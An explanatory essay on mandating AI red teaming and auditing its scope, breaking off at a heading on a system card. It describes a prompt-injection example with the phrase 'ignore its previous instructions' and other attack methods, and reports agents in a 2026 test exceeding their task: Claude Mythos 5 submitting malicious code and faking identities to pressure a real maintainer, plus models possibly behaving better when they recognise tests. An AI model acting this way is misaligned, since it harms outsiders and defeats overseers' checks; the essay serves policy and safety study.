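# Should AI red teaming be required by law, and how should audits describe what it covered?

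## Red teaming, evaluation and audit: what each one is

AI red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail so that its developer can find the flaws before they do harm. Testers act as attackers or careless users and look for inputs that lead the system to do something it should not, such as reveal private data or help with a crime. By 2024 every major developer claimed to do some form of it, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Legislators now have to decide whether to make red teaming compulsory and, if so, what an independent auditor should tell the public about how much of a system the testing covered.

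The question is pressing in December 2026 because several deadlines are close. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with a White House task force to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire (2026), *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*. Congress has three serious bills on the most capable models, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that all three would set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require independent evaluators to test such models for catastrophic risk. The House version lacks it, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree, according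 to Mendelsohn (2026), *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document "adversarial testing", which covers red teaming and related ways of attacking a model. So the dispute is partly about whether such a duty should exist and partly about how it should work. People on all sides use "red teaming", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, sometimes interchangeably, and a legislator who confuses them may require the wrong activity.

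### From war games to chatbots

As early as the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union in its exercises, against a "blue team" that played the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) notes that the idea is hundreds of years older, with roots in religion as well as war. The military sense always covered more than breaking into things. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on the subject, counts simulations and "alternative analysis" as red teaming along with "vulnerability probes", so by his definition a team can red-team a battle plan without leaving the room. A reviewer for NDU Press (2017) found his definition slightly different from the common one.

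Computer security specialists borrowed the term and narrowed its meaning. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, started a red team for information systems in 1996. "We found specific weaknesses in every system," the team's leader, Ruth Duggan, said in Sandia's *Keep telling yourself*. A Sandia conference paper, *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999), recommends the method especially for systems still in development, when designers can easily change them. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how companies came to hire outside hackers, whom they had once regarded as criminals, and how by the early 2010s firms such as Google and Facebook were routinely inviting the public to report security flaws.

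Microsoft set up a dedicated AI red team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team at first looked for ordinary security holes and for ways to fool classifiers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the team had many more products to test and a new kind of failure to look for, in which a system writes something harmful without anyone breaking into it.

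President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contains the most quoted definition of AI red teaming, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order lists discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws, so the definition goes well beyond security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but researchers still start from its wording. Feffer and colleagues find the definition strikingly vague because it doesn't specify which flaws a red team can be expected to catch, who besides the developer should take part, what resources the testers need, or how to document the results.

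Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. "Structured" means that someone decides beforehand what to attack and why, and someone keeps a record. Not everyone agrees that the definition should include careless users. Microsoft's team plays harmless users as well as hostile ones, because some systems fail without any attacker. But a security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in his profession see tests for fairness or transparency and say "that's not really red-teaming". The objection is consistent with the term's history, but a definition that left out careless users would exclude much of what AI developers now call red teaming and much of what regulators want from them.

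### One email assistant, seen through each method

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant, built on a language model, that summarises a user's email. This example can illustrate every method. A red teamer plays a scammer and sends the user an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and display a malicious link. The attack can work because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. If the assistant ignores the hidden text, the tester rewrites it, perhaps in another language or inside an image, and tries again. A successful exercise produces a working attack and an explanation of the weakness it exploits and the harm it could cause.

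Red teaming is one kind of model evaluation, which Ofcom defines as any way of assessing a model's capabilities by a given metric. A **benchmark test** is another kind. Testers might feed the assistant a thousand stored emails, two hundred of them with hidden instructions, and count how often it follows those instructions. Every competing assistant gets the same emails, so a buyer can compare the scores. The testers don't adapt the emails to the assistant's replies, and the emails include only attacks that the benchmark's designers thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red teaming "is not safety benchmarking" because benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already described. A red team can adapt its attacks and try new ones, but its results are hard to compare because each exercise uses different attacks.

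A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do. For the email assistant, testers might check whether the underlying model could write a scam message good enough to fool a particular person, whether or not the finished product would produce one. In practice, capability evaluation and red teaming overlap. Scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop biological protocols, and OpenAI counts that work as red teaming. Feffer and colleagues found that some early exercises called red teaming consisted mostly of open-ended exploration of what a model could do.

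Sandia's *Assessment Choices*, a fact sheet for organisations buying security services, recommends ordering a **penetration test** to learn whether and how someone can breach your security. The testers would attack the mail server, the login page and the database, and might never touch the assistant's language model. A red team starts from a particular adversary and asks what that adversary would want and try. The two can merge, as in one Microsoft operation where the testers used prompts in a little-used language to discover a system's internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions, and then executed the script to extract private user data.

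A **bug bounty** is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The email company might pay for each new way of hiding instructions in a message. These outsiders choose what to test, so the company learns very little about what nobody tried.

An **audit** is an independent check of stated claims or practices against set criteria, and it ends with a reported conclusion. Suppose the email company states that it tests the assistant against hidden instructions before every release and fixes each serious finding. An auditor would pick some releases, compare the dates of their test records with the release dates, trace the serious findings to their fixes, and report whether the statement holds. The auditor might do all this without prompting the assistant. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to financial accounting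 firms, which investigate and verify what a company says about itself.

### Why a red team is not an audit, and how one can be audited

Feffer and colleagues report a warning from the security researchers Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one could lead people to share less information about possible vulnerabilities. Presumably this is because a red team works faster when a system's designers say where they suspect it is weak, and designers who expect to be graded have a reason to withhold that information.

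Auditing and red teaming also treat rules differently. An auditor needs criteria that exist before the work begins, while a red team is useful because it looks for problems that no criterion covers. Singh and colleagues describe military red teams as standing outside an institution's standard procedures for this reason. Sandia's fact sheet makes the same distinction, matching security audits to clients who need to know about compliance with a standard, and red teams to those who face adaptive adversaries and run custom or critical systems. These are practitioners' judgements, and nobody in this literature has measured how much an audit reduces candour.

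An auditor can still examine red teaming as a practice. If a developer publishes the claim "we red-teamed this model extensively", an auditor can check whether the team attacked the version that the public received, whether the testers had the time and access that the developer reports, and whether the published summary leaves out serious findings. The auditor can do this however many flaws the red team found. Wood and Duggan's problem returns in a milder form, because engineers who know that an auditor will read the logs may write less in them. The auditor can limit this effect by judging how the developer ran the exercise and responded to its findings, without counting each flaw against the developer.

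### Who tests, and what they test

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish internal red teams, made up of the developer's own employees, from external ones. An external evaluator is any tester whom the developer does not employ, whether or not the developer pays for the work. Feffer and colleagues argue that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants the release, and that an external team that recommends blocking one often has no power to do so.

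In manual red teaming, people write prompts and read the answers. In automated red teaming, software or another AI model generates the attacks, and a classifier often grades the results. Many teams combine the two methods by having people find a promising attack and a program produce thousands of variants.

A team first needs a **threat model**, a description of who might cause harm, with what skill, access and resources, and why. Ahmad and colleagues put the question as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the email assistant, one threat model is a scammer who can send the victim a message but cannot see how the company configured the assistant. Another is a dishonest administrator inside the company, and it needs quite different tests.

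**Safeguards** are measures meant to stop a model or its users from doing harm, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring that leads to account closures. Readers need to know which safeguards were on to interpret a result. Red teaming the finished product tests how well its safeguards hold. To learn what the model could do if they failed, developers use a **helpful-only model**, which has been trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse. A raw model has had neither kind of training. Ahmad and colleagues caution that raw models are harder to use and generally do not show everything a model can do, so a test on one can understate the danger.

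Developers usually report these exercises in a **system card**, a document that is published with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A report's **scope statement** is the part that describes what the testers examined, under which conditions, and what they left out.

### Requiring red teaming and requiring an audit

A red teaming law requires somebody to attack the model, while an audit law requires the developer to let an independent party check its claims or conduct. A company can meet either requirement without meeting the other. It might attack its email assistant for months and file a report that nobody outside the company verifies, or it might pass an audit of its compliance with its own safety plan when that plan contains no red teaming.

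The measures under discussion in late 2026 fall on different sides of this line. The White House accord commits companies to hire auditors, while the Massachusetts provision would require testing by outsiders. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that California's frontier AI law of 2025 leaves developers to design their own risk practices and publish evidence for them, and empowers government bodies to verify what they say. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models, whereas the other two bills in Congress rely on independent verification organisations.

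In a letter to the US Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of organisations asks for independent evaluations and for auditing that is "both mandatory and conducted independently". A statute could require both, with the auditor checking the evaluators' work, but its drafters would have to write two separate duties. If they want attacks on the model but write only "audit", they may get a review of documents.

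### Two hard cases

In August 2023 thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, took turns attacking language models from several companies. This fits the definition of red teaming, provided that the organisers set tasks and keep the results, because the participants try to find flaws by acting as attackers, though some security professionals would call it a public demonstration. The test is narrow. Feffer and colleagues report that testers in crowdsourced exercises, some of them paid crowdworkers, spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, that those at live events could complete only one, and that they reached the models only through a standard software interface. Under that pressure people chose whatever was easy to break, and harder areas could go untested. The implied threat model is a curious person with about an hour. Such an event might well satisfy a statute that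 said only "conduct red teaming", even for a model whose main danger is misuse by a patient expert.

The other case has no human attacker. One AI model writes prompts, the target model answers, and a classifier labels the answers harmful or harmless. In some versions, the attacking model uses those labels to write better prompts. DeepMind tested its Gopher model with language-model attackers. The definition doesn't require a human adversary, so this is also red teaming as long as someone has chosen the threat model and the attacks follow it. It becomes closer to benchmarking when the developer stops generating new prompts and runs the same list on every later model. The classifier needs as much scrutiny as the attacker. Feffer and colleagues observe that developers train such classifiers on existing collections of offensive dialogue, which cover only certain kinds of bad reply. An automated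 exercise can therefore make millions of attempts and still miss a harm that its classifier has no examples of.

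## What a red-team result shows and what it leaves unknown

Suppose a red team attacks the email assistant for two weeks. If one hidden instruction makes the assistant display a malicious link, the developer knows that the assistant can fail in this way. If every attack fails, the developer knows only that these testers, with this much time and access, did not find a way in. No finite number of failed attacks can prove that no email can hijack the assistant, because that is a claim about every email anyone could write. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

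A successful attack proves that a flaw exists in the version the team attacked, under the settings the team used. On its own, it doesn't show how often that flaw would cause failures in ordinary use or how much harm would follow.

A clean result is stronger evidence that an assistant has no serious flaw when the testers were likely to find one. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw. If the red team would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 17%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. Nobody knows these detection rates, and they depend on the test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that an AI agent's measured capability changes when testers raise the limit on how much computing power it may use.

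### How much a thousand clean attempts prove

If the attempts are a random sample of the use the developer cares about, a test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Let p be the unknown share of emails on which the assistant fails. The probability that it handles n independent emails correctly is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result is considered implausible if its probability is below 5%, so the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A thousand attempts without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 0.3%. The approximation is accurate enough above about thirty attempts.

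An upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate would still allow an assistant that handles a million emails a day to fail on 3,000 of them. The bound also shrinks slowly with more testing. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs three million attempts without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the testers notice every failure. If the classifier that grades the assistant's replies catches only half of the bad ones, the bound doubles to 0.6%. Medical researchers face the same problem with drug trials that report no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

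The attempts must also be independent. Testers who run a hundred prompts ten times each have made a thousand attempts, but if the assistant responds to each prompt in much the same way every time, they have learned about as much as they would from a hundred. The bound they can justify is then closer to 3%.

### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

The 3/n bound on the assistant's failure rate applies to emails drawn at random, but an attacker chooses what to send. If one odd phrase always hijacks the assistant and occurs in one ordinary email in a million, a random sample of a thousand emails will miss it 99.9% of the time. A scammer who discovers the phrase can put it in every message and succeed every time, even though it causes a failure in only one ordinary email in a million.

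Attackers also change an attempt when it fails, and they can study a defence after its designers have finished working on it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of the 12 had recorded almost no successful attacks.

Dividing three by the number of prompts a red team tried does not give a valid upper limit on the attack success rate, because the team chose its prompts and each one depended on the last. In principle, one could count attackers instead of attempts. If thirty people, picked at random from all potential attackers, each spent a week and failed, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 10% of potential attackers would succeed in a week. But nobody has a list of potential attackers to sample from, and attackers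 share their discoveries, so one person's success can quickly enable others to succeed.

### What persistence does to a low failure rate

Developers often report an **attack success rate**, the share of attempts in a test that produced the forbidden behaviour. Few attackers stop after one attempt, so even a 1% rate can leave them a high chance of eventually succeeding. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

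| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The middle row shows the failure rate that a thousand random attempts with no failures cannot rule out. If the assistant did fail that often, someone who made another thousand attempts would have a 95% chance of making it fail at least once, and someone who made about 230 would have an even chance.

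Real attackers can do better or worse than the formula predicts. If the assistant always responds to the same prompt in the same way, repeating the prompt is useless. If the attacker learns between attempts, the odds improve as the attack goes on. Safeguards can help by limiting k. For example, closing an account after ten suspicious messages limits the attacker in the top row to about a 10% chance of success, at least until the attacker opens another account. A reported attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states how many attempts it allowed and whether the rate is per attempt or per campaign.

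### Estimating what two teams both missed

When red teams find flaws, the developer will want to know how many remain. Ecologists have a method for counting the fish in a lake without draining it, and it also works when two red teams attack the same system separately.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the email assistant, another finds 15, and 5 flaws appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 15 are a quarter of the total, which is then about 60. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap (20 × 15 / 5 = 60). The two lists together contain 30 different flaws (20 + 15 − 5), so about 30 remain that neither team found.

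The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. A standard 95% interval runs from about 38 flaws to about 128. If the teams had shared 4 flaws, the estimate would have been 75, and with 6 it would have been 50. It therefore matters what counts as the same flaw, which is hard to decide when testing language models. For example, two prompts that hide an instruction in different languages might be two flaws or two examples of one.

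The method assumes that the developer fixes nothing between the two exercises, that the teams work independently, that someone matches the lists correctly, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The last assumption is almost certainly false. Suppose the assistant has 20 easy flaws that each team has a 50% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones that each team has a 5% chance of finding. Each team will find about 14 flaws, 10 easy and 4 hard, and they will share about 5, nearly all easy. The formula then gives a total of about 38, when there are actually 100. The estimate is too low because both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, and this overlap makes the search look more complete than it was.

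In the extreme case, there are some flaws that neither team can find. If the first example had a hundred more flaws that appear only in a language nobody on either team speaks, the counts would still be 20, 15 and 5, and the estimate would still be 60.

The estimate can also be too high. If the developer asks one team to attack through text and the other through images, the teams will share few findings, which inflates the estimate. If they share none, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. But underestimates are probably more common, because red teams mostly know the same published attacks and use similar tools, so the result is best read as a rough minimum.

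### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI discovered a serious flaw in a model while testing for something else. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models over 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour.

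On 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff then found that, across 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken 19 actions outside the task, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

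These runs show that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but not how often it would do so elsewhere, and AISI is cautious on that point. The public never had access to this configuration of the model. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the rules allowed no solution, though it misbehaved in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

The same test shows how little a few clean runs can prove. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together account for 78 runs, which leaves 44 for the other five models, or about nine each. None of those five did anything that AISI counted as unsanctioned. But nine clean runs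 give an upper bound of about 28% (by the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so few runs), so they can't show that a model is any safer than Mythos 5. The runs also weren't all independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub, which hosts the project, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### Replaying the incident

During the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it believed the targets weren't real people. They stopped the original record just before the model submitted its malicious code and condensed the record into a summary, as agents routinely do on long tasks. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a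 real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

The researchers tried up to 16 such edits, with 25 runs at each of nine levels. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

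Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would answer that attacking would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the mismatch between the models' answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models. Still, a red team that only asks a model what it would do can find no problem in a model that would fail when it acts.

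To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models through them several times. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
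| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. But among OpenAI's models, attempts rose from none by GPT-5.5 to nearly a third of runs by GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

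Two models have clean records, but the last column suggests the records mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, such as trouble setting up an account, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the reasons one would hope for. Its 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 1% on its attack rate by the 3/n formula, or nearer 3% if the three runs of each scenario tend to turn out alike. That bound applies to simulated security challenges like these and depends on the model treating a simulated challenge as it would a real one.

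### When the model recognises the test

The fall in attacks could mean that Anthropic has improved its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend, or that the newer models have become better at recognizing a test. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' step-by-step reasoning for signs that they suspected a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, raised it much more often and were also better at identifying the test's purpose when asked afterwards. The researchers say they cannot confidently tell which explanation is correct.

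The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the model. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Of 300 clean runs, only 30 then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper bound rises from 1% to 10%. Even that may be too low, since the scenarios most likely to elicit bad behaviour may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. Running more tests of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without showing whether the tests represent real use.

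A model that suspects it is in a simulation may misbehave because it has concluded that nobody real can get hurt, in which case a test would exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke the rules of its task.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad results on these grounds, because models also describe real situations as simulated. Mythos 5 described its situation this way while attacking a real maintainer, often on poor evidence. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such files. The people running a test can also be wrong about its conditions. In a separate set of incidents that Anthropic investigated,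 Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

A model's awareness of testing weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a finding of misbehaviour. An auditor who reads "no failures in 300 runs" needs to know how often the model suspected a test as well as what the testers tried. Evidence of that suspicion currently comes mostly from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify either. If a model recognised a test but wrote nothing about it, their count would not include it.

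## How a developer's own red teaming should be recorded

A red-teaming exercise that finds no problems means little unless readers know who attacked the system, for how long and under what conditions. Outsiders can learn this about a company's internal testing only if the developer keeps a record. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what such a record should contain. They studied six exercises: Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

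Only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one published its full set of 38,961 attacks. None disclosed its complete cost. Developers often described their fixes too vaguely for a reader to tell whether they had dealt with the problem. The organisations chose what to publish, and their internal records may have been much better. But Feffer and colleagues worry that without more detail, red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company gets credit for red teaming regardless of what it found.

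One proposed set of questions covers red teaming in three phases. Before an exercise, the team should record which version of the model it will attack, which safeguards are on, the threat model, why it chose to target a particular vulnerability over others, and what would count as success. During the exercise, the questions cover the testers' instructions, tools, access and resources, and whether those resources match a real adversary's. Afterwards, they cover what resources the exercise used, whether it met its own success criteria, who will fix the flaws, and how to tell whether the fixes work.

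The question bank is a starting point, and Feffer and colleagues leave its evaluation to later research. One of its questions covers whether someone could reconstruct the exercise, but none requires a log of every attempt or the reasons for the release decision, both of which an auditor would need.

### Decisions before the first attack

A team begins by choosing which harms to look for. Microsoft's red team, which had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, starts from the harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a language model that is far more dangerous when used to summarise patient records than when used to help with creative writing. The team also considers what the model can do. A small model that can't read an encoding such as base64 won't follow instructions hidden in it, so testing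 that attack would waste time. The record should list the risks that the team considered but chose not to test, with reasons, because readers can't tell from the results alone whether an omission was deliberate.

In its threat model, Microsoft records the system, the actor the testers imitate, the attack techniques, the weakness they exploit, and the impact. It also records the steps someone else would need to reproduce the attack. In one case, the system was a model that reads both images and text, and the actor was a hostile user. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers placed similar instructions on top of an image. In another case, the actor was an ordinary person in distress, and the testers held long conversations with a chatbot to see how it responded.

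The team then has to identify exactly what it is attacking, and a product name is not enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations, with additional safeguards in Fable that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release. The record therefore needs a version identifier, the operator's standing instructions to the model, the filters in force, and the tools the model could use.

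The entry on the team should give its size, expertise, languages and employer, and its relationship to the people who built the system. At Microsoft, for example, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. The record should also include the exact instructions the testers received. According to Feffer and colleagues, specific instructions bias testers towards problems someone has already thought of, while vague ones can produce findings with little relevance to real use.

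The team should write its scoring rules before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to redefine a failure. If an AI model does the grading, the record should name the model and report how often people agreed with its grades. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI graders work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the researchers have relied on human experts.

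### From the first attempt to the release decision

The basic record of the exercise is a log of every attempt, with the full input and output, the time, the tester, the settings and the score. It must include failed attempts, because the success rate depends on them. For example, 38 successes in 400 attempts is a rate ten times higher than 38 in 4,000. The log must also define an attempt, which could be a single message, a whole conversation, or one of many repeats of the same prompt. Repeats matter because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

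Software should write this log automatically. Testers who keep their own notes will tend to leave out attempts that seemed pointless.

Each finding needs its own entry, with the steps to reproduce it, its severity, and how often the attack worked when the tester repeated it. The follow-up depends on the kind of flaw. In one Microsoft operation, testers found that a video-processing service used an outdated software component, which let an attacker reach internal resources with a malicious file. The fix was to update the component and cut it off from the network. An auditor could confirm this by checking a version number and a network setting.

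A flaw in a language model is hard to fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces a harmful answer, the testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work as well. The developer might train the model further or add a filter, but the main evidence that either has helped comes from a retest. A good retest repeats the original prompt many times and also tries new variants, because a filter may block one phrase without removing the weakness. The record should give the version tested for every result, since a model may go through several rounds of attack and repair, as Microsoft's Phi-3 models did, and the log would otherwise be confusing.

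The last entry should record who made the release decision and when, which findings were still open, and why that person accepted them.

### An invented exercise

Suppose the company that makes the email assistant keeps the following record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk chosen | Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant display a malicious link or a false statement |
| Risk left out | Leaks of other emails, because the test setup had no mailbox |
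| Threat model | A scammer who can email the victim but cannot see how the company configured the assistant |
| Version and safeguards | Build 7, with the input filter on |
| Interface | A chat window without tools, into which testers paste emails |
| Team | 12 employees: nine security engineers and three customer support staff |
| Instructions | "Write emails that make the assistant pass on the sender's link or claim", in English only |
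| Time and computing budget | Three weeks (15 working days), with no automated attack tools |
| Attempts | 4,000 conversations, each counted once |
| Scoring | An AI grader scored every conversation, and a tester confirmed each failure it flagged |
| Findings | 38 failures, each from a different prompt |
| Fixes | 31 fixed in build 8, seven still open |
| Retests | 20 of the 31, on build 8, with ten repeats of each prompt and no failures |
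| Release decision | The head of product approved build 9, which the company had trained further to give more helpful summaries |

The attack success rate was 0.95% (38 of 4,000 attempts). Twelve testers worked for 15 days, so each made about 22 attempts a day. That is a reasonable pace for writing emails by hand, but it leaves little time for an elaborate attack.

The company could truthfully announce that it had fixed 82% of the 38 failures, but it retested only 20 of them, or 53%. Of the other 18, seven had no fix and 11 had a fix that nobody had checked. A single clean retest is also weak evidence that a fix worked. If the fix did nothing and the prompt still worked 30% of the time, one retest would come back clean 70% of the time. Repeating the prompt helps, because ten retests would all come back clean only about 3% of the time, but even ten clean results can't rule out a success rate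 as high as 26% for that prompt.

A larger problem is that the team attacked build 7 and retested build 8, but the public received build 9, and there are no recorded attempts against that version. The company trained build 9 further, so the earlier results might not apply to it, and the company would need to rerun at least the 38 successful prompts to find out. If only the layout of the window had changed, the results would probably still apply. The released assistant can also search a mailbox and send replies, which it could not do in the chat window.

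### What the EU Code requires in a Model Report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most capable models can follow to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it. A developer that signs the Code agrees to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Measure 7.3 sets out how the report must document the search for serious risks.

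The developer must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks. For each evaluation, it must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and what it did to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where they exist. The report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks from the model at its full ability. That comparison would help in a case like the email assistant, where the record includes results with the filter on but not what happens if a scammer gets past it.

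Measure 7.3 also requires a description of the access and other resources that the testers had. An appendix describes what is adequate. Testers should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and skills that match those of the people who might misuse the model. The appendix gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, including time to design the tests and analyse the results. The Code wouldn't apply to an email assistant as such, but the invented exercise lasted 15 days, which is short by that standard.

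The developer must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any other records that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. Five samples let a reader see what the test looked like and judge whether the tasks were realistic, but they are far too few to check the results. Five conversations drawn at random from the invented exercise would have less than a 5% chance of including any of the 38 failures. A reader would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

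Other measures cover topics missing from the 2024 question bank. The developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, describe what would make that justification no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines the justification, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes. The developer must keep its detailed description of the evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

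Measure 7.3 doesn't require developers to list each finding with its fix and retest. They have to describe their safeguards and the limitations of those safeguards, but the email company could do that accurately without revealing that it had not retested 11 of its fixes. The public may see even less, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It also lets them remove sensitive details. There is a good case for some secrecy, since attackers could use a complete log of successful attacks. Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers could at least publish what their exercises cost, which carries little risk and would help outsiders plan their own.

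### OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra

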